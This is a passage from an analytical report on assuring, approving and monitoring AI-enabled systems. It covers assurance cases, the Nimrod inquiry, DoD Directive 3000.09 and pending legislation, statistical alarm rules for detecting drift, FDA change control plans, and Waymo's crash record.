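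An analyst with several minutes could mark the vehicles in an image before the detector's boxes appear, but a helicopter crew on final approach has no time for this and has to prepare in training. The Army's experience with Patriot suggests that such training has to be extensive. After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But the courses did not become much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews trained on a few known failures may learn to recognize only those failures.

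Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest monitoring operators in service for unusual patterns in the advice they accept, although they have not tested this. Acceptance rates alone can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, perfect reviewers will accept 95 percent of the proposals, but so will reviewers who approve all 50 wrong targets and reject 50 good ones. A unit can tell the two apart by inserting cases with known answers into exercises and counting both the wrong targets accepted and the good ones rejected.

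Central Command responded to the Minab strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*). The software could help if it finds recent images or notes that planners would have missed, but it will probably confirm the mistake if it relies on the same outdated database.

### Whether speed leaves more time for judgment

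Supporters of Maven reply that faster tools give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that before these tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analyzing it. CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous, but it reports no error rates.

The argument is sound up to a point, but the commander decides how to use the time saved. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes, 97 for collecting data and 3 for analysis, and software cuts the collection to 7 minutes. If the team handles the same number of targets as before, it can analyze each one for 93 minutes, but if it handles ten times as many, it still has only 3 minutes for each. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

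Some situations require the faster pace. Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that a crew who interfered too much would make the defense worse. A strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years is rarely so urgent, so a commander can set a minimum review time for such targets, require a recent image and limit how many targets each team handles in a shift.

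## Making the assurance case and getting approval

A program office that has tested the vehicle detector and trained its crews may have thousands of pages of results. An official then has to decide whether these results justify flying with the detector. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the results to that decision, so that someone who did not do the work can look for weak steps.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

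*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than one vehicle in 10,000". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often leave the argument unstated, including the assumption that the test landings resemble real ones. The case also needs context, meaning the conditions in which its claims hold.

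Specialists use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn part of an assurance case. A crash on an undetected truck would contradict the claim. Mislabeled test images would discredit the evidence. If all the images came from summer flights, the evidence could be accurate and still fail to support a claim about winter.

A short case for the detector might make the top claim that crews will land on an unseen vehicle no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The context for this claim would be one helicopter type, a frozen version of the software, trained crews, and the heights, cameras and visibility specified in the written requirement. Four sub-claims would support the top claim.

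| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is on the chosen site at most once in 100 flight hours | Two years of the squadron's flight records | The squadron may move to a more crowded district | Approval lapses after a move until someone makes a new count |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 of these vehicles | 3,000 independent approaches without a miss | 3,000 approaches support only 1 in 1,000 | None yet |
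| When the detector misses, the crew and other sensors also miss at most 1 time in 10 | Trials with vehicles that the detector is known to miss | Heavy dust hides a vehicle from everyone | Crews may not land in heavy dust without a working lidar |
| The aircraft runs the version that testers examined, and its warnings arrive in time | Release records, and timing on the aircraft's own computer | A mechanic may load an older version | The system checks its version at start-up |

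If the first three sub-claims are true, the accident rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, as the top claim requires. But the second sub-claim is still in doubt, because the tests support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the accident rate is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. This raises the risk from Medium to Serious on the U.S. Air Force's scale, so the program executive officer, rather than the program manager, has to decide whether to accept it. If the case had left out this doubt, the decision would have wrongly gone to the program manager. The office could also run more tests or improve the other safeguards.

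Small doubts also add up. If the office is 95 percent confident in each of the four sub-claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80 percent, because the four 5 percent chances of error may sum to 20 percent.

### York's method for learned components

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the best-known method for building the part of an assurance case that covers a learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces both evidence and a piece of the argument.

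The team first sets the scope by deciding which safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system the learned component must meet. In this case, it must meet the limit of one missed vehicle in 10,000. In the second stage, the team translates that limit into requirements for the model. Some concern performance, such as how early a warning must come, and others concern robustness, such as how well the detector must work with low sun or a dirty lens. People who know the job then check that a model meeting these requirements would be safe enough.

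In the third stage, the team specifies what would make the images relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. If the team has few images of snow, it has to record and justify the gap. In the fourth stage, the developers train the model and log their choices, for example why they preferred a network that misses fewer vehicles but raises more false alarms. In the fifth, people with some independence from the developers verify the model on data that the developers have not used. In the last stage, the team puts the model into the aircraft, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and examines what happens when the model is wrong.

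A failure at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the detector misses trucks under trees, the fault may be in the training images or in a requirement that omitted tree cover.

AMLAS suits a frozen detector trained on labeled photographs, the kind of model it was mainly written for. It is much harder to apply to a commercial general-purpose model, because the buyer cannot see how the vendor carried out the third and fourth stages. AMLAS also starts from the system's safety requirements, so if the hazard analysis has missed a danger, a team can complete all six stages without finding it.

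### Cases for general-purpose models

Lee and colleagues give three reasons why traditional assurance cases do not fit general-purpose models. Developers discover what such a model can do after training it, so nobody can list its failures from a design. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer, and the buyer does not control updates to the model.

They respond with a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, and templates for combining them. For a targeting assistant, one claim might be a constraint, such as that it cannot send a strike order, and evidence about its software permissions could support this well. A claim that its advice is good is harder to support. Where there is no right answer to check against, Lee and colleagues suggest a comparative argument, for example that officers make serious errors no more often with the assistant than without it. They acknowledge that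 this is weaker, partly because nobody may ever have certified the existing process as safe.

They also propose software that would update a case after each test, a validator for outside assessors, and a registry of past versions. These tools would help a reviewer see what had changed since the last approval. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake can waste money but is unlikely to kill anyone. It therefore gives little evidence of whether the templates would help a reviewer find a lethal fault.

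### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment beside a very hot air duct with gaps in its insulation. The compartment had no fire detector or extinguisher.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and about 30 percent were unclassified, but the company gave its customer the impression that the job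 was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports properly.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if the only evidence is 30 years without a particular accident, the chance of another 30 without one is just 50 percent. The aircraft's use had also changed in 1982, when Nimrods began refueling in the air during the Falklands War.

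A better template would probably not have saved XV230. The Nimrod had no learned component, but a team using AMLAS could make the same mistake in the first stage by accepting a poor hazard analysis. Independent reviewers offer little protection if they do not read the evidence. This safety case was badly done, and nobody counts the accidents that good ones prevent, so the accident does not show that safety cases are useless.

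### Looking for reasons to say no

Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A team that sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. The criticism applies strongly to learned components, because a developer with a million test images can nearly always find some impressive results.

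Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. He also wanted the people who operate and maintain a system to help write its case, so that consultants would not produce a document nobody used. A short case is easier to challenge but can omit unfavorable results, so reviewers still need access to the full evidence.

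Another remedy is to include the doubts in the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the team to look for defeaters, answer the ones it can, and state which remain. For the vehicle detector, the program office could pay a second team to write the strongest case against fielding it, and give the decision authority both cases. The second team could always find more doubts, so the office would have to limit its time and ask it to rank the doubts by how much harm could result if they proved correct.

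The office can also decide before the tests what result would count as a failure and what happens if the evidence is incomplete. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) tried this in an analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise, so under the rules set in advance the result went to an engineer for judgment instead of counting as a pass. Without such a rule, a team under pressure might have accepted the favorable number.

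### Civil approval routes

Who reads the case, and what that person can do about it, varies a great deal between sectors.

| Product | Who decides before use | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The FAA or EASA | Compliance with airworthiness rules, usually through recognized standards |
| Car in the United States | The manufacturer | Its own certification that the car meets federal standards |
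| Automated car in the European Union | A national approval authority | Test results, a documented safety argument and an audit of the company's safety management |
| Medical device in the United States | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for most devices above the lowest risk class | Similarity to a device already on the market or, for the highest risks, evidence of safety and effectiveness |
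| Autonomous weapon in the United States | Senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt | That it meets conditions set by the Pentagon |

Aviation has the strictest approval route but lacks a finished standard for learned components. EASA's 2024 guidance classifies AI applications by how they share work with people. Level 1 applications assist a person and Level 2 applications team with people, with finer divisions by how much authority the person keeps. The vehicle detector would be Level 1 if it only drew boxes for a helicopter crew. Under the guidance, developers should also carry out learning assurance, the extra checks on data and training that turn the V-shaped engineering process into a W-shaped one.

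Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are jointly developing the standard that should make this routine, ED-324/ARP6983. It sets out a development process for machine-learning parts of aircraft systems. In October 2026, Tan described it as still a draft, and its listed due date was December 31. Once it is published, regulators must also recognize it before a manufacturer can rely on it. Until then, a manufacturer has to negotiate much of the required evidence for each project.

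An FAA-sponsored group asked what all approved products must have in common and proposed three "overarching properties". The specified behavior must be what users need, the product must behave as specified, and anything else in the product must not cause unacceptable harm. The third is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything else it has learned. For example, a detector might rely on roads in the background, which no one asked for and its developers may not know about. The report that presents these properties is not official FAA guidance.

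American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency mainly investigates faults and orders recalls afterward. States can add their own rules, and California requires permits for driverless cars. Self-certification gets new software onto the road quickly, but the public may be exposed to a fault before any regulator has seen it. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter comparison than the average driver.

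Most AI medical devices in the United States have reached the market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. The FDA may have approved that device by comparison with an older one, so a long chain of approvals can rest on little direct evidence. The FDA asks for fuller arguments where experience has shown a need. For example, after many failures of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, it began asking their makers for assurance cases.

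### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American rule on approving weapons that can select targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

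The same vehicle detector could fall on either side of this line or outside the directive. The directive does not apply when an unarmed helicopter uses the detector to check a landing site. An armed drone that uses it to show the crew possible targets is semi-autonomous as long as the crew selects each target. A munition that follows the detector's boxes to a truck the operator chose is also semi-autonomous. But if the operator tells the munition to find and strike any armored vehicle in a valley, it is autonomous, because a general class of vehicles does not count as a specific group.

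Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a case that the definitions do not settle. A brigade sends a drone swarm to strike a particular tank formation it saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks as part of the group the commander selected. A program manager needs the answer to know whether the weapon requires a senior review. Testers would have to measure how often the detector mistakes another tank for one of the originals.

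Targeting software such as Maven may combine the sensor data and propose the target, while the weapon only flies to the coordinates. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, the most important error could occur in software that the weapon's reviewers never examine. Broadening the definition of a weapon system in this way would require many more reviews, including some of software that only sorts reports.

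### Tests, reviews and exemptions

The directive's testing requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a program uses. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. After the first operational test, any change requires new checks that critical safety features still work.

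The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence", and by minimizing failures it means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. A rule that covers everything from defensive guns to drones can reasonably omit a number, but each program must then choose one and defend it. An assurance case would be a good place to do so, though the directive does not explicitly require one.

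Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need to see completed tests, trained operators, a final legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in use.

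Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo. It probably covers many of the weapons that protect bases against drone swarms. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to reform the long approval process for counter-drone weapons.

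But Patriot in automatic mode would probably fall under the same exemption, and it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with supervisors present. Exempt weapons still have to pass the directive's tests, but those tests could miss this kind of failure if they don't include friendly aircraft that look like missiles.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing section, but under a waiver, the three officials who would have checked that the testing was adequate no longer do so. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive its testing requirements separately.

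Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also wants national law and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, whereas the directive bans no category outright.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without such approval. Officials sometimes overstate this requirement. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", which ordinarily means that a person approves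 each attack.

Just Security notes that "appropriate" has no agreed definition and that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the requirement hard to test. A program can make it testable by writing down which decisions a person must make, what information that person will have, and how many seconds they will have to decide. Testers can then measure how often operators under realistic pressure notice a wrong target and stop the attack.

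### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days of June 5, 2026 (by September 3), and to review it every year. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

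The update was still pending on July 24. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. It is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. A program manager with a weapon in development should ask the Pentagon's policy office which version applies and plan to meet the 2023 test requirements either way, since they describe evidence that any careful reviewer would want.

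### What Congress has done and proposed

Congress already requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The rule appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

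Congress therefore learns of a waiver after the fact and cannot block it under this rule. It gets no notice of a weapon in an exempt category, because such a weapon needs no waiver. It is unclear whether the rule covers a decision by the Barrier Removal Board, which would rest on the board's own authority rather than the directive's.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, would write reviews much like the directive's into law and extend them to AI capabilities that are not weapons. Each approval would last three years, and weapons already approved or exempted under the directive would need a new review. The bill would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

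The bill creates two levels to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it defines them by how dangerous a failure would be. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. These definitions help with sorting weapons, but a designer cannot use them to determine what the operator of a Level 2 weapon must be able to do.

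Some of the bill's provisions could weaken existing checks. The directive requires three approvals at each review. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, would conduct the first review alone and the second in consultation with the vice chairman. The bill would also exempt supervised defensive weapons from its reviews and test requirements. The directive's tests would still apply to them, but only while the Pentagon kept that part of the directive.

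Another exemption would allow a weapon that no one continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and if no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. This would let people outside the Pentagon block the weapon, but the provision might not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled against similar congressional vetoes in 1983.

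The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its version of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text is more specific about human control. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon must keep records of how it selected targets. Testers can check these features. The text would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would give reviewers evidence from other programs.

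The committee made the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring adequate tests. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the details to the department. According to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026), Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, so a program manager cannot yet treat either version as a requirement.

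### What an outside regulator adds

The three officials who review an autonomous weapon are senior enough to stop it, and they know more about war than a civil regulator would. But they work for a secretary who wants weapons fielded quickly, and the working group that advises them consists entirely of government staff. An aviation regulator is independent of the buyer. It can also compare applications from rival companies, so it may recognize a fault that one of them has already had to fix.

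Internal rules are also easier to ignore. Officials acknowledged that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). By contrast, a manufacturer that ignored an aviation rule could not legally sell its aircraft.

An outside regulator can still fail if it relies too heavily on the company it regulates. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and it received information about the software in fragments. The software contained no machine learning, but a regulator could easily become even more dependent on the developer of a large neural network, because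 few people outside the company would understand how it was trained.

A civilian regulator for weapons would need access to classified data and enough staff to respond in wartime. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain instead set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. A similar American body could read classified test results without answering to the program's managers. For its review to be more than a formality, it would need its own engineers, the power to withhold approval, and a direct way to tell Congress when someone overruled it.

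## Monitoring and updating the system in service

An official who approves the vehicle detector approves one version of it for the conditions its testers examined. Both the version and the conditions soon change. Farmers buy different trucks, mechanics fit new cameras, and the squadron moves to another region. An enemy who sees which vehicles get attacked learns which decoys work. If the system uses a general-purpose model, the supplier may also replace that model several times a year.

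Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies of such maintenance problems. They warn that the problems can stay hidden until performance falls or the system fails. Their guidelines include continuous monitoring for drift (gradual distribution shift).

### From the log to a new release

Monitoring starts with a log in which the aircraft should store, for each use, the image, the detector's boxes and confidence scores, the software version, the time and place, and what the crew did. Every week the unit draws a random sample from the log, and people who have not seen the detector's boxes label the images. The sample must include images in which the detector found nothing, so that the unit can discover vehicles it missed there.

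Before fielding the detector, the program office sets an alarm limit for the number of errors and names the person who must act when the count reaches it. Investigators then look first for simple causes, such as careless labeling, a dirty lens or the wrong software version. Meanwhile, the commander can restrict the detector to conditions where it still works, return to the previous version or withdraw it. Returning to the previous version helps if an update caused the fault, but probably won't if the enemy has started using a new decoy.

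If the model is at fault, the contractor collects images of the new condition and retrains the model. Testers then check the retrained model on images the contractor has not seen, and the decision authority releases it, perhaps to a few aircraft first. The contractor should not treat boxes as correct labels just because crews accepted them, since the next version would then learn the errors crews missed.

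### An alarm rule

Suppose the office accepted the detector at an error rate of 2 percent, and the unit checks 500 outputs a week. It should expect about 10 errors, though chance alone will produce 7 in some weeks and 14 in others. If p is the error rate and the outputs are independent, then

chance of reaching 20 errors = the sum, for k from 20 to 500, of (500 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

At an error rate of 2 percent, the chance of 20 or more errors in a week is about 0.3 percent, so an alarm set at 20 would sound by chance about once in six years. If the error rate doubles to 4 percent, the unit should expect 20 errors a week, and the alarm will sound in only about half the weeks. The unit then has about a 90 percent chance of catching the change within three weeks.

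| Outputs checked per week | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm at 2 percent error | At 3 percent | At 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 errors | 0.3% | 12% | 53% |
| 500 | 16 errors | 5% | 43% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 33 errors | 0.4% | 31% | 89% |

Lowering the limit to 16 catches most doublings in the first week but causes two or three false alarms a year. This is worthwhile if the response to an alarm is to label another 500 outputs the same day, but not if every alarm grounds the fleet. Checking more outputs improves detection without adding many false alarms, but it requires more labeling.

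Detecting small increases requires counting errors over a longer period. A second alarm set at 60 errors over four weeks would rarely sound by chance, but would catch a rise in the error rate to 3 percent about half the time. The unit should also draw its sample from many flights, so that one bad flight does not set off the alarm.

An overall error count can hide a serious fault that occurs in only one condition. Suppose 25 of the 500 outputs come from dusty flights, and the error rate in dust rises from 4 percent to 20 percent. The unit would see about four extra errors a week, which would seldom trigger an alarm set at 20 errors. Dangerous conditions therefore need their own samples and alarm limits.

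The rule also fails for very rare errors. If the detector may miss only one vehicle in 10,000, checking 500 vehicles a week would reveal two or three misses a year, and about five if the rate doubled. When the permitted error rate is this low, the unit has to monitor milder events, such as late warnings, and rely on the other safeguards.

### When nobody learns the truth

The alarm rule assumes that somebody can find out whether an output was right. This may not be possible if the truck is a burned wreck in territory no one can visit, or if the officer refuses the strike and the truck drives away. Labelers can look at the image again, but if it is too blurred to show what the truck was, their agreement with the detector is weak evidence that the detector was right.

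Suppose the detector labels 1,000 vehicles "armored", and the unit later learns what 100 of them really were and finds that 2 labels were wrong. If the unit chose those 100 at random, 2 percent is a reasonable estimate of the error rate. If they were the easiest to check, the number of wrong labels among all 1,000 could be anything from 2 to 902. A unit that leaves the 900 unknown cases out of its reports will appear to know much more about the detector's error rate than it does.

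The unit can recover some of the missing evidence by sending a second sensor to check a random sample of detections before the vehicles move. It can also test the detector on its own side's trucks, whose positions and types are known, and regularly fly it over a range stocked with the enemy's latest decoys. The vehicles in these checks may differ from the ones that matter most, but the checks are better than counting every unchallenged label as correct.

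Some alarms need no labels. Software can compare this month's images with the test images, or watch for a jump in the number of boxes per flight. Such a jump might mean more false detections or more vehicles, so it is a reason to investigate but does not measure error. An enemy may defeat these alarms with a decoy that looks exactly like an armored vehicle, because the detector would draw a high-confidence box around it and nothing in the log would look unusual.

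### Which changes need which tests

Change control means deciding how much of the old evidence will still apply before changing the system. A program office might use rules like these for the vehicle detector.

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New color for the boxes | Check that crews can still read the screen |
| New confidence setting | Rescore stored outputs and count the extra misses or false alarms |
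| Retraining for the same use and conditions | Regression test, then an acceptance test on new images |
| New camera | New images and instrumented flights, because the input has changed |
| Another supplier's model | Full retest, including crew trials |
| New use or operating domain | New hazard analysis, full retest and new approval |

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same cases to find those that only the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old detector makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and the new one makes 150. The overall error rate has fallen, but the new version may have corrected 120 of the old errors and introduced 70 others. If many of those 70 are ambulances labeled as armored vehicles, the office should reject the new version.

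Every fault found in service should be added to the regression cases. These cases cannot replace an acceptance test on new images, because test cases lose value with reuse. Tukur and colleagues also list among the maintenance problems "undeclared consumers", which are other systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. If an intelligence office has been feeding the model's boxes into its map, a change that is harmless to the helicopter crew could corrupt that map.

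### Approving changes in advance

A medical-device maker in the United States must normally return to the regulator before making a change that could significantly affect safety. For software that learns, this could mean a new application for every retraining. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how a maker can instead get approval for a limited set of future changes along with the original device. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.

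The three parts of the maker's plan list specific changes, set out how the company will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The test methods include pass marks fixed in advance and data kept away from the developers. The plan should also state what triggers retraining, how the company will monitor the device afterward, and how it will tell users about the update. If a new version misses its pass mark and the company cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and not release that version.

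The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which prevents a slow decline. If each update were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to lose half a percentage point, six updates could take a detector from 95 percent to 92 percent even though each one passed the comparison.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive-care patients. The maker has approval to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. The maker can release a version that meets those terms to hospitals without further review. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan included no test of it. Similarly, a program that analyzes skin lesions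 could move to new smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification, but not to a thermal camera.

A military decision authority could approve the detector's routine retraining in the same way and require a full review for new weapons, regions and sensors. The method suits narrow models better than commercial general-purpose models, because the buyer of a general-purpose model often cannot list what the supplier will change. It also relies on the maker to run the tests honestly. The guidance is not binding, but a medical company that departs from an approved plan risks legal action, including seizure of its devices. A military program would need a comparable penalty, such as automatic loss of permission to fly the detector.

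### What a team can test in 30 days

Under the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, a primary criterion for buying new models is whether the supplier can meet the 30-day deadline for deploying them. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects shorter timelines for testing and authorization, and more weight on how often a supplier updates its product.

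Thirty days is enough for useful tests if the program has prepared them. For example, a program might have 600 stored requests and agreed marking rules for a targeting assistant. Software can run the requests in a day and score those with definite answers. If two officers each spend ten minutes grading every answer, the work takes 200 hours, or one week for a team of five. A red team could spend the second week attacking the model. For the remaining two weeks, the new model could run beside the old one on real requests. Nobody would act on the new model's answers, but officers would examine the cases where the two disagree.

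Repeating the grading for 12 releases a year would take 2,400 hours, slightly more than one officer's working year. This workload is modest for one assistant, but it multiplies with the number of uses and suppliers. More releases also give substandard models more chances to pass by luck, as repeated attempts at one test do.

A month is too short to see how a model performs across seasons, whether officers gradually stop checking it, or how an enemy adapts. Monthly replacement also limits how many of each model's outputs the unit can check. At 500 checks a week, it would examine about 2,000 outputs before the next model arrived, enough to estimate an overall error rate of 2 percent to within about 0.6 percentage points. But a condition present in 5 percent of the outputs would contribute only 100 checks and about two errors.

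The strategy leaves some room to deal with this because it requires a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days but does not require every use to switch by then. An office assistant could change first while the targeting assistant keeps the version that passed testing. The strategy also requires modular systems so that programs can replace one component without rebuilding the rest, which would also make it easier to restore the old model. Suppliers could help by giving testers access before public release, since contracting and network security will otherwise take up part of the 30 days.

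### Waymo's record

Waymo has the best-documented civil record of a learned system in service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95 percent.

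Waymo did these calculations itself, but it bases the crash counts on federally required reports and publishes the data for others to check. The human crash rate is adjusted upward because people fail to report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). The mileage data came from Waymo because no other company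 publishes enough of its own.

Results for single cities depend more on the method. The IIHS news release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35 percent for San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland, whereas the company adjusts for the streets its cars use most. Injury figures also make driverless cars look safer because many of the cars carry nobody who could be hurt, as was true of 31 of the 64 vehicles in the IIHS sample.

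Data from a fleet this large can show that a common kind of accident has become rarer on the roads where it drives, but showing anything about deaths takes much longer. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about one fatal crash would be expected in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance is weak evidence of fewer deaths. The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

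The human rates in both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars have had problems. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after 13 incidents in which they drove into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides, and it gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections. On November 5, three cars entered another construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

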